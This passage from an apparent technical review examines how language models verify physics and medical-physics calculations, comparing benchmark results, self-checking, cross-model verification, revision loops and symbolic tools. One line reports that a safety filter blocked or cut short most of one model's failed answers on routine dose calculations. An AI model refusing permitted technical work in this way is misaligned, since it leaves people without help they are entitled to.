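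The Physics-Verifier could miss this error too. The units and constants are right, and the solution uses kinetic energy where it should. The check on unsupported assumptions might catch the error, but only if the model detects an assumption that the solution never states. A more specific rule would be more reliable, such as requiring relativistic formulas whenever the kinetic energy exceeds 1% of the rest energy.

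The general verifier is more likely to catch the error if the solver writes down the premise. Suppose the solver starts by stating that the electron moves much more slowly than light. The answer of 0.626*c* contradicts that statement, so a check for contradictions can find the problem without using relativity.

The training data of any capable language model includes plenty of relativity, so a general verifier could also recognise the error unaided. Yu and colleagues say that the General-Verifier on its own lacks domain-specific rigour, but they don't report which errors it missed. A better test is to give models faulty calculations from a specialised subject and see which errors they catch.

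### Planted errors in medical physics

Nusrat (2026) ran such a test in *MedPhysBench*, using calculations from hospital physics, where staff routinely check one another's radiation dose calculations. Ten programs generate problems and compute the reference answers. Five of them also write a colleague's worksheet, which is either correct or contains one planted error. The later steps carry the error forward, as they would on a real worksheet.

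Each model did three separate tasks with the same inputs and no tools. It solved the problem itself, checked the full worksheet, and checked the colleague's final result without seeing the working. The test had 600 problems to solve, plus 150 correct and 150 faulty cases for each kind of check. The two most expensive models did half of the test.

Of the 150 planted errors, 58 used a wrong formula or quantity, 44 left out a factor, 34 were arithmetic slips and 14 were unit slips. A verifier that only redid the arithmetic of each step would catch 23% of the errors. Wrong formulas and missing factors make up two-thirds of the total, and finding them generally takes some knowledge of the method.

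| Model | Own calculations correct (%) | Worksheet: errors caught (%) | Worksheet: correct ones rejected (%) | Result only: errors caught (%) | Result only: correct ones rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 100 | 1 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7 | 99 | 2 | 99 | 11 |
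| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5 | 90 | 3 | 95 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0 | 95 | 42 | 92 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7 | 83 | 5 | 97 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8 | 96 | 67 | 90 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5 | 82 | 5 | 96 | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 69 | 61 | 95 | 71 |

The top four models in the table and Claude Fable 5.1 each caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both formats and rejected at most 4% of the correct calculations. Claude Fable 5.1's low score for its own calculations is misleading because in 26 of its 30 failures, a safety filter blocked the response or the response broke off early.

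The worksheet prompt included instructions to act as a medical physicist and check all formulas, numbers and arithmetic, but it didn't list the errors to look for. The best models therefore didn't need a specialist checklist to find most mistakes in these calculations.

The errors were fairly easy to notice, though. In 85% of cases they changed the final result by at least 5%, and a simple rule that flags results outside the usual range would catch 37% of them without any calculation. Each faulty worksheet also had only one error, and its inputs were correct.

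The benchmark also contained a false premise. Two programs, written separately from one specification, agreed on all 60,000 problems used to compare them. Nusrat later read the original report on radiation shielding and found that the specification had misstated one of the rules. The agreement had shown only that both programs followed the specification. The error affected few problems, and regrading them did not change the groups of models in the ranking.

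### How seeing the working changes the check

Six of the seven weaker checkers rejected more correct calculations when given only the result. For gpt-oss-20b, the false-rejection rate rose from 5% to 39%. The likely reason, which Zhou and colleagues also gave for mathematics, is that verifiers compare the candidate with their own wrong answers. Nusrat simulated such comparisons using each model's answers from the solving task. For five of the seven models, the simulated false-rejection rate was within three percentage points of the real one.

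These false rejections could cause a revision loop to replace correct values with wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b made 71 false rejections in total, and each came with a wrong "corrected" value. Where errors are rare, false rejections would also outnumber the errors correctly caught.

But showing a verifier the worksheet can make it accept errors it would otherwise catch. GPT-6 Luna caught all 44 missing factors when given only the result, but only 33 when given the worksheet. Even Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol accepted two worksheets that used the wrong reference temperature, but rejected both calculations when given only the results. A likely explanation is that a worksheet draws attention to the steps it contains, and each can look right even if something is missing.

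A result check can miss errors that cancel. In the hardest beam-calibration problems, GPT-6 Luna often made two mistakes that pushed the dose in opposite directions. Seven of its 20 answers were close enough to count as correct, and four of those seven contained both mistakes. The rod solution with two wrong values and the right period is a similar case, except that here the errors arose naturally.

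### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Nusrat then tested one specific error. A radiotherapy machine measures out radiation in monitor units, and the physicist calculates how many units will deliver the prescribed dose. In these problems, the hospital has calibrated the machine at a point slightly more than 100 cm from the radiation source, but the tumour is exactly 100 cm from the source. Radiation is stronger closer to the source, so each unit delivers a higher dose to the tumour than to the calibration point. The physicist has to correct for this with the inverse-square law.

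In one example, the calibration point is 101.5 cm from the source, so the correction is (101.5/100)² = 1.030 and the correct setting is 307.7 units. A worksheet that omits the correction gives 317.0 units, which would deliver about 3% too much radiation. As in the electron example, every number on that worksheet follows correctly from the formulas as written.

Nusrat ran 20 versions of this problem on three of the best models and three weaker ones.

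| Model | Own calculations correct (of 20) | Faulty worksheets caught (of 20) | Wrong results caught (of 20) | Correct results rejected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

The three best models caught every faulty worksheet. The weaker three accepted between 16 and 18 of the 20, but apparently for different reasons.

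Claude Sonnet 5.5 seems to lack the relevant knowledge. It left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, and for five of the worksheets it accepted, it wrote that this kind of setup doesn't need one. That is true of machines calibrated at the tumour's distance, so the model applied a real rule outside the conditions where it holds. It caught all 44 missing factors in the main test's worksheets, so it did not generally overlook omissions. High reasoning effort helped only a little, raising its main-test score on this type of problem from 1 to 6 out of 20.

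GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of the 20 calculations it did itself, but it often didn't use this knowledge when checking and accepted 16 worksheets that left the correction out.

One possible fix is to have the verifier solve the problem in a separate run and compare its answer with the one being checked. Going by the models' own calculations, GPT-6 Luna would then have caught at least 17 of the 20 errors and rejected three correct results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have passed all 20 wrong results and rejected all 20 correct ones, so a verifier like Sonnet needs the missing fact from another source, such as a written rule, a program or another model.

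Checking a bare result differs from solving the problem separately. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 20 of its own calculations right, but when checking results it accepted six wrong ones and rejected six correct ones, usually because it left out the correction when recalculating. Seeing the colleague's number may have influenced it, though the test can't establish that.

Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, and all 20 cases are versions of one calculation. So the test shows that both kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are.

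### Errors that appear only in combination

Some errors take no special knowledge to understand, but a verifier can see them only by putting two pieces of information together. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this with scientific claims in *When Verification Fails*. They gave models a claim and evidence from a clinical-trial report, a table or a chart. The model was supposed to accept the claim only if the evidence supported every part of it.

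Suppose a table shows that 12 of 40 patients responded to drug A and 10 of 25 responded to drug B. Someone claims that more patients responded to drug A and that it therefore had the higher response rate. The first part is true and easy to look up, but checking the second requires dividing the responses by the group sizes. The rates are 30% for drug A and 40% for drug B, so the second part is false.

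Liu and colleagues argue that models tend to check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if that part holds. Existing benchmarks rarely expose this tendency, because they usually make a claim false by changing its most prominent part, such as a number. For each type of evidence, Liu and colleagues therefore built about 200 false claims whose most prominent part was true.

All eight commercial models in the main comparison rejected a smaller share of these claims than of ordinary false ones, for every type of evidence. The rejection rate fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 13 to 27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Listing the relevant facts separately did not consistently improve results. Explaining how the facts fit together helped, which suggests that the models could find the facts but often failed to combine them.

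A long derivation creates the same difficulty. The electron solution might state on its first line that the speed is low and reach 0.626*c* a page later. Each line could pass a step-by-step check, and the verifier would find the contradiction only by comparing the two lines.

This evidence is indirect, because the main tests used claims rather than derivations and most of the models are now well behind the best. Liu and colleagues did run a small test in which GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, checked its own solutions to competition mathematics problems. Telling it to verify every part raised its score from 0.29 to a still poor 0.35, on a measure that credited a rejection only if the model identified the actual error.

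### Comparing answers across subjects

Subject knowledge matters even when the verifier has the correct answer. A photon's energy can be written as *hf* or as *hc*/*λ*, and these are equal only because its frequency and wavelength satisfy *c* = *fλ*. A verifier that lacks this knowledge might reject a correct answer.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) compares models trained specifically to check answers with general language models. It contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Each question has a reference answer and a response from the model QwQ-32B, which experts labelled correct or incorrect. The paper reports accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of correct responses that the verifier accepted).

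The trained verifiers generally had higher accuracy and the general models higher recall. When verifiers saw the full response but could give only a very short verdict, the best trained verifier, xVerify-9B-C, had an accuracy of 91.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, had an accuracy of 83.5% but a recall of 93.7%. Since 45% of the responses were correct, these figures imply that the general model accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. For xVerify-9B-C the share was between 4% and 7%. (The range reflects an apparent mix-up in the published tables, which swap its recall figures with those of a smaller model.)

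In physics, however, the best general model was more accurate than the best trained verifier, at 95.4% against 93.8%. When the verifiers could write longer responses, the general model Qwen3-14B also moved slightly ahead overall, at 91.1% against 90.9%. Specialised training therefore gave only a modest advantage even in 2025, and all of these models are now old.

Zheng and colleagues built a harder test by choosing cases on which other models had disagreed and adding answers rewritten in equivalent forms. The test has 500 cases in each of five subject areas, and every verifier they tested was least accurate in physics. GPT-5 scored 74.6% in physics and 89.0% in biology. SCI-Verifier-8B, a small model they trained to reason briefly before giving a verdict, scored somewhat higher, with 79.6% in physics and 94.4% in biology. Its training data came from the same process as the test, which probably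 gave it an advantage.

Such scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. The trained verifier xVerify-8B got about 93% of Li and colleagues' physics cases right but only 55.6% of Zheng and colleagues'. Both benchmarks also test whether an answer matches a reference, so they give little evidence of how well a verifier would judge a physics argument without one. A verifier can use *c* = *fλ* to match the two photon formulas and still miss that a derivation used classical mechanics where it needed relativity.

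### Rejecting steps that an expert may skip

A general verifier can also reject a solution for leaving out something that experts in the subject take for granted. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by allowing solutions to skip standard algebraic and logical steps. The General-Verifier should object only if a solution omits a critical step, such as the derivation of a "non-trivial result", or jumps straight to an answer.

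What counts as non-trivial depends on the subject and the reader. A physicist would accept a solution to the electron problem that starts from (*γ* − 1)*mc*² = *eV*, since the relativistic energy formula is standard textbook material. A verifier that can't tell which formulas are standard might require a derivation. The same applies to the formula for a swinging rigid body in the rod problem, although deriving it might be the whole exercise in a proof-based course.

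Making the verifier stricter doesn't solve this. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept only fully supported claims, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had looked better at catching false claims, but it accepted only 53% of the true claims about charts, compared with 76% for Gemini. With stricter prompts, Gemini moved towards the same balance of errors. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from how readily they rejected claims, rather than how well they could tell true from false.

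Mistral Large 3 is a more extreme case. In Nusrat's test, it caught 96% of the faulty worksheets but also rejected 67% of the correct ones. The worksheets spelled out every step, so skipped steps can't explain the rejections. Correct solutions that leave routine steps to the reader might be rejected even more often.

In PhysicsMinions, as in Huang and Yang's pipeline, the solver can dispute an objection by explaining the step more clearly. If the objection was only that a standard formula had no derivation, the solver can add one or two lines without changing the physics. A list of results that solutions may use without proof would prevent some of these disputes, but neither verifier's prompt includes one.

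## Choosing which model does the checking

Both checklists can run on any language model, and the choice of model can matter as much as the checklist. In Nusrat's radiotherapy test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left a correction out of its own calculations and then accepted most of the worksheets that left out the same correction, while three other models rejected them all. If Sonnet is the solver, it will probably miss this mistake when checking its own work, and any of those three models will probably catch it.

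The verifier can be the solver itself, a related model, an unrelated model, or a model trained to verify. Using the solver is simplest, but researchers have doubted this approach since at least 2023.

### Early doubts about self-correction

Several early experiments suggested that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that some of these experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the model never revised an answer that was already right.

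In the next experiment, the model had no answer key. It answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on planning problems and puzzles, where a program can check any answer exactly. One puzzle was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 solved 16% of these on its first attempt, but only 2% when it criticised and revised its own work, so it must have discarded some correct first attempts. When a program checked the answers instead, GPT-4 solved roughly 40%. Most of that gain came from the program's verdicts rather than its explanations, since it remained when the program gave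 no explanation and GPT-4 simply tried again.

The best current models are much better checkers than GPT-4 was, and several caught nearly all the errors in Nusrat's main test. But Nusrat planted those errors, so the test doesn't show how well a model finds its own mistakes.

### Related and unrelated verifiers

Lu and colleagues directly compared models checking their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. They tested 37 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to school mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. The main comparison used the 21 models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or reasoner. These came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

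They ranked the arrangements by verifier gain, the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision matters here because it is the limit of a simple procedure in which the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Suppose the verifier accepts a share *s* of all candidates. On each draw, the chance of a correct and accepted candidate is *c*(1 − *r*), and the procedure reaches another draw with probability 1 − *s*. The chance of ending with a correct answer is therefore

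*c*(1 − *r*)[1 + (1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² + …] = *c*(1 − *r*)/*s*,

which is the precision.

Verifier gain predicts the improvement from resampling exactly for a single problem, but it can overestimate the improvement for a mixed set. Suppose a solver always succeeds on half the problems and never on the other half, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate and 30% of wrong ones. Precision over all candidates is 77%, compared with the solver's accuracy of 50%, so the verifier gain is 27 points. But resampling doesn't improve accuracy, because on the impossible problems the solver resamples until the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Verifier gain is therefore better for ranking pairs of models than for forecasting a score.

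By this measure, verification helped least when a model checked its own solutions, slightly more when it checked those of another model in the same family, and most when it checked those of a model from a different family. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own solutions. More accurate models accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

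Lu and colleagues tested whether similarity explained this by comparing the solutions of 12 models. The more a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more of the solver's wrong solutions the verifier accepted. Across the 108 pairings of models from different families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. The family name is only a rough guide to similarity, though. The "DeepSeek" models in this study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model, so in some of the cross-family pairs both models derive from Qwen.

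A second explanation is that strong reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from a separate self-check. The search measures how often a model sounds as if it is checking, not how well it checks. The explanation is plausible, but four families are too few to establish it.

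Verification helped most in Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It helped less with graduate science questions and factual recall, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Physics problems involve both kinds of checking. A verifier can substitute a solution back into an equation even if it couldn't have solved the equation itself, but it can't confirm that the equation applies unless it knows the physics.

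One weakness of the comparison is that each arrangement involves different solvers. A strong model that checks its own answers has to catch a strong solver's mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues found harder to detect. When it checks models from other families, many of the solvers are weaker, so there are more mistakes to remove and they are easier to spot. Some of the advantage of cross-family checking may come from this difference. A fairer test would give every verifier the same wrong answers.

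### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran that test with questions about medical images in *Verification Mirage*. Six fairly small vision-language models answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six. The verifier worked in a fresh context and was not told which model had written an answer. The statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient each verifier was overall and how believable each model's errors were.

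All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own. If 40% of candidates are correct and the verifier rejects 5% of those, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% when it checks another model's answers to between 48% and 41% when it checks its own. At 41%, the check adds almost nothing, since the solver is right 40% of the time without it.

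These models were also poor verifiers. When they checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones, and close to half of their verdicts were mistaken. Jin and colleagues found more false acceptance on medical images than on everyday ones, so these rates probably don't carry over to written physics. The models' preference for their own errors is more likely to carry over, because Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text.

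One remedy is to hide the candidate and have the verifier solve the problem again. This exposes careless slips but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. It would have worked well for GPT-6 Luna in Nusrat's test, but when Jin and colleagues tried it on known wrong answers, the second attempt repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases.

A narrower question worked better. In Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck method, the model first answers again without seeing the candidate, then writes a neutral question that separates the two answers. A fresh run looks at the image and answers only that question. The final step compares this observation with both answers and keeps the candidate only if the observation supports it. For the swinging rod, the equivalent question would be how far the centre of mass is from the pivot. The simple-pendulum formula applies only if the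 centre of mass is at the end of the rod, while the correct formula puts it in the middle. A model might answer that question correctly even if it had chosen the wrong formula.

MirageCheck lowered the false-acceptance rate to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method tested. But when right and wrong answers are weighted equally, its verdicts were correct only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was enough to keep accuracy from falling over five rounds of revision, but not to raise it meaningfully. The models' average accuracy started at 41.20% and fell to 38.58% with ordinary self-checks as feedback, but ended at 41.27% with MirageCheck.

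### When revision breaks more than it fixes

The decline in that loop occurs because revision can correct wrong answers but also spoil right ones, and a more accurate solver starts with more right answers that revision could spoil.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for eight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Their system, Thought-ICS, makes the model write one complete step at a time. If the model later judges its answer wrong, it identifies the first step it considers faulty, and the system goes back to the step before and continues from there. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if the steps it kept contained no error.

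The models were reasonably good at revising wrong solutions when an answer key marked which ones were wrong, and accuracy rose by 20–40%. Without the key, they had to decide what to revise. Samanta and colleagues tried using a single verdict and three ways of combining nine verdicts from the same model.

| When the system revises | Wrong answers flagged (%) | Right answers left alone (%) | Right answers broken (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) |
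|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict is "wrong" | 68.3 | 66.9 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Any of nine is "wrong" | 94.6 | 30.9 | 21.4 | 8.1 |
| Most of nine are "wrong" | 70.2 | 69.9 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| All nine are "wrong" | 34.7 | 94.6 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The last two columns are percentages of different groups, right first answers and wrong first answers, so the net effect depends on how often the first answer is right. With a single verdict, a solver that starts at 60% accuracy loses 10.9% of its right answers (6.5 points) and corrects 6.2% of its wrong ones (2.5 points), finishing at 56%. If the same rates held for a weaker solver, revision would break even at a starting accuracy of about 36% and help below that.

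Nine verdicts did little better than one because they were far from independent. If each verdict had been a separate trial with a 66.9% chance of passing a right answer, under 3% of right answers would have passed all nine, but 30.9% did. The extra verdicts make the system stricter or more lenient but add little information.

*Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding condition for a verifier that comments on every step as the solver works. The share of steps that are wrong and get corrected must exceed the share that are right and get rejected. This is demanding because most steps are right. About 95% of the labelled steps in the paper's verifier training data were valid. At that rate, even a verifier that corrected every wrong step would do net harm if it rejected more than about 5.6% of the right ones.

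This may explain why self-checking worked so well for Huang and Yang on olympiad problems. Few first attempts at such problems are complete proofs, so there are few correct proofs for the verifier to reject by mistake. Their verifier may also have been better, since they used much stronger models than Samanta and colleagues did.

Samanta and colleagues found a safeguard that needs no second model. Their improved system discards the revisions and returns the first answer in two cases: when the model runs out of rounds without accepting an answer, and when it calls its answer wrong but can't find a faulty step. Revision had turned 77.4% of the right answers wrong in the first case and 51.3% in the second. When the model ended by accepting its revised answer, revision had turned 2.5% of the right answers wrong and fixed 6.4% of the wrong ones. The safeguard made the net effect of revision positive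 at nearly every round, and a physics loop could adopt it directly.

### Choosing among attempts

Keeping the first answer as a fallback is a small step towards a design in which the solver writes several complete solutions and the verifier picks one. A wrong verdict then does less harm, because it doesn't remove a correct solution from the pool. The verifier also only has to rank the solutions, not decide whether any of them is good enough, so a lenient verifier that would accept almost everything can still rank a correct solution above an incorrect one.

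The simplest case has two independent attempts at a problem that the solver gets right with probability *c*. Both are right with probability *c*², and exactly one is right with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*). If the verifier picks the right one from such a pair with probability *q*, the chance of success is

*c*² + 2*c*(1 − *c*)*q*.

This exceeds *c* whenever *q* is above one half, so any verifier that ranks better than chance helps. At *c* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.775, success rises from 60% to 73%. Revision can lower success, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 60% to 56%.

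The value of 0.775 comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which describes a way to get finer rankings from an ordinary model. The verifier reads two attempts side by side and scores each on a 20-point scale. The method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, instead of taking the single score the model would print. If the model gives a 60% probability to a 5 and 40% to a 4, the result is 4.6, where an ordinary judge would record a 5.

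One task in Terminal-Bench, for example, was to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One attempt compared the old and new results on the real database. The other skipped this check and was wrong. Over 100 trials, a judge with a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score 88 times and scored the correct one higher 12 times. With ties broken at random, the judge would be right about 56 times. The averaged score on the 20-point scale was higher for the correct attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times.

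The verifier in these tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was older and weaker than the solvers it checked. It chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 and raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. In an earlier post about the method, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a rise from 81.8% to 86.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the solver. So an unrelated verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the solver to be useful. However, the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so these gains amount to three or four tasks.

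The gains are smaller than the formula might suggest because real attempts aren't independent. A solver tends to succeed on all five attempts at a task or fail on all five, and in either case choosing between them makes no difference. A perfect chooser would have reached 92.1% with GPT-5.5's attempts, so the verifier achieved a bit over a third of the possible improvement. For the missing dose correction, even a perfect chooser would gain nothing with Claude Sonnet 5.5, because all 20 of the model's answers omit the correction.

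In these two tests the verifier and solver came from different companies, so the tests don't show that a model can choose well among its own attempts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by combining a majority vote over the model's answers with its own verdicts on them. The unmodified model's verdicts hardly changed the results on three mathematics benchmarks and lowered the score on a fourth from 14.3% to 10.7%. Once trained to judge its own answers, the model gave verdicts that raised three of the four scores by 1.2 to 3.4 points and left the fourth unchanged. The largest gain, on a 30-problem contest, amounts to one extra problem solved.

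### Training a model to verify

Chen and colleagues' training method is similar to the usual one for reasoning models, but it rewards the model only for judging answers, not for solving problems. The model attempts a set of mathematics problems, and a program checks its answers against a key. The model then judges its own answers, half of them right and half wrong, and is rewarded for each correct verdict.

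It still became a better solver. Averaged over six benchmarks, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% after ordinary training on solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. Alternating between the two kinds of training beat training on solutions alone at all three sizes, with a best score of 40.3%.

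When checking another model's solutions, the models trained on verdicts beat those trained on solutions by 16 points at the smallest size, 11 points at the middle size, and less than one point at the largest, 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues didn't test larger models, but the shrinking lead is a reason to doubt that the advantage would persist at larger sizes.

DeepSeek applied the idea at much larger scale in DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from November 2025 that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Models trained on final answers had accepted invalid proofs too readily, so DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs scored by human experts. A verifier can correctly give a bad proof a low score but list faults that aren't there, so DeepSeek added a second check on whether the listed faults are real. It then used the verifier's scores as rewards to train the model that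 writes the proofs. That model also grades its own proofs, and it gets a higher reward for identifying a flaw than for wrongly grading a proof as correct. As the proofs improved, they became harder to judge, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on difficult cases to produce new training labels.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. These results are the strongest evidence that a model can learn to check its own work. However, they depended on a lot of computation per problem, and they don't show how well an unrelated verifier of similar quality would have worked.

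Sun and colleagues compared a specialised verifier with self-checking more directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can read diagrams, as the solver and another as the verifier. The verifier trained on 2,792 dialogues in which a guide corrects a solver's mistakes. To test self-checking, they replaced this verifier with copies of the solver saved at five stages of its training.

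On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, training with the specialised verifier led to a score of 51.07%, while the five self-checking setups scored between 46.93% and 49.62%. The best of those five used the untrained solver as the verifier, so practice at solving problems had not made the solver better at checking. The solver seems to have trained alongside the specialised verifier, which may have given that setup an advantage. In a comparison without solver training, the effects were much smaller. The specialised verifier raised the score from 46.83% to 47.23%, and an untrained copy lowered it to 45.69%.

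On this benchmark, scores were slightly lower with two larger open models as the verifier than with the specialist, at 50.84% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 49.87% for QVQ-72B. Two commercial models did better than the specialist, with scores of 52.34% for GPT-4o and 53.55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both did worse than it on MMMU, a test that covers many subjects. A team with access to a strong unrelated model may therefore gain little from training its own 8-billion-parameter verifier.

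A solver can also be trained to check its own work. In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions that include a check and a repair after a faulty step, and they report higher accuracy on visual mathematics problems. But GPT-4o wrote many of the example repairs, and a stronger model ranked the later attempts, so the small model learned to check itself from other models' judgments.

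### Two prompts on one model

PhysicsMinions uses the same base model for the solver, the Physics-Verifier and the General-Verifier, and changes only the prompts. Both checks are therefore self-verification, even though the two verifiers use different checklists.

A separate prompt can still help. GPT-6 Luna often failed to apply its knowledge of the dose correction when checking, and an instruction to compare the distances might have fixed that. The Physics-Verifier's checklist similarly directs the model to units, constants and assumptions that it might otherwise skip. But the checklist contains almost no physics. If the base model wrongly treats a formula as valid, the solver will use it and the Physics-Verifier will probably approve it. The General-Verifier makes the same mistake about the formula and doesn't check for that kind of error.

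The evidence from Lu and colleagues and from Jin and colleagues favours running at least one verifier on an unrelated model, and the Physics-Verifier is probably the better one to move. Many of the faults on the General-Verifier's list, such as a contradiction or a missing sub-answer, are visible in the solution itself, so the same model has a fair chance of finding them on a second reading. Noticing a missing piece of physics requires knowledge that isn't in the solution, and the same model may lack it. No experiment here has tested this with physics derivations, but it would be easy to test by keeping both prompts and changing the model behind one of them.

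An unrelated model can still share misconceptions with the model it checks, because developers train their models on many of the same textbooks and websites. A short program avoids that risk for units and arithmetic.

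## Handing checks to code, algebra systems and proof assistants

A program that tracks units or redoes arithmetic is not subject to misconceptions about physics, but it has no information about the problem beyond its input. A person or a model has to translate part of the solution into exact input, and the program then checks one narrow property of that input. This check is close to error-free, but the translation can go wrong in all the ways that a solution can.

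### What each tool needs

The swinging rod shows how the tools differ. A unit library is software that attaches a unit to every number and gives an error if metres are added to seconds. It accepts the wrong simple-pendulum formula for the rod because that formula is off only by a numerical factor. Numerical substitution puts values into a formula and recomputes the result. It would catch an arithmetic slip, but here it uses the same wrong formula and reproduces the solver's 2.01 seconds.

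A computer algebra system, such as SymPy, manipulates symbols exactly, so it can check a claimed solution by substituting it into an equation. For small swings of a pendulum, the period *T* has to satisfy *I*(2π/*T*)² = *mgd*. If the claimed solution is the simple-pendulum period, the left side becomes *Ig*/*L*. For a uniform rod, that is *mgL*/3 while the right side is *mgL*/2, so the program rejects the answer. But if the solver supplies the equation and has mistaken the rod for a simple pendulum, then *I* = *mL*² and *d* = *L*. Both sides equal *mgL*, so the program accepts the wrong period even though its algebra is correct.

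A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, checks step by step whether a proof written in a formal language establishes a formally stated theorem. For the electron accelerated through 100 kilovolts, a solver could state the theorem that if ½*mv*² = *eV*, then *v* = √(2*eV*/*m*). The theorem is true for positive values, and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the premise doesn't hold at that voltage.

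| Tool | Input | What the program settles | What a model or person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit library | Every quantity with its unit | Whether the units agree | Whether the formula is right, including its numerical factors |
| Numerical substitution | A formula and its values | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether the formula and values fit the problem |
| Computer algebra | Equations and a claimed solution | Whether the solution satisfies the equations | Whether the equations describe the situation |
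| Proof assistant | A formal statement and a proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the statement says what the problem asked |

Substitution also can't detect missing answers, a limit that Yin (2026) calls the completeness blind spot in *Grading the Graders*. Suppose a problem asks for every angle at which a ball launched at 20 m/s lands 30 metres away on level ground. The answers are about 23.7° and 66.3°. A solution that gives only 23.7° still passes, because substitution checks only the answers given. Yin's own system made this mistake when it answered *a* = 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2.

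To catch missing solutions, the algebra system can find all the solutions itself and compare them with the proposed set. This works only for equations the system can solve completely. Testing more sample points helps less, since a missing solution can always lie between them. Missing solutions caused all three false acceptances in one of Yin's runs of 20 problems.

### A solver built from stored formulas

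Vo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework*, built a deterministic physics verifier that solves the problem itself rather than only checking a formula the solver supplies. It takes only the question as input, extracts the variables and units, finds a matching relation among its stored formulas, solves it and converts the result to the right unit. A typical problem is to find the current through a 2-ohm resistor connected to 12 volts. The verifier replaces the model's answer only if its confidence in the rule is at least 0.98.

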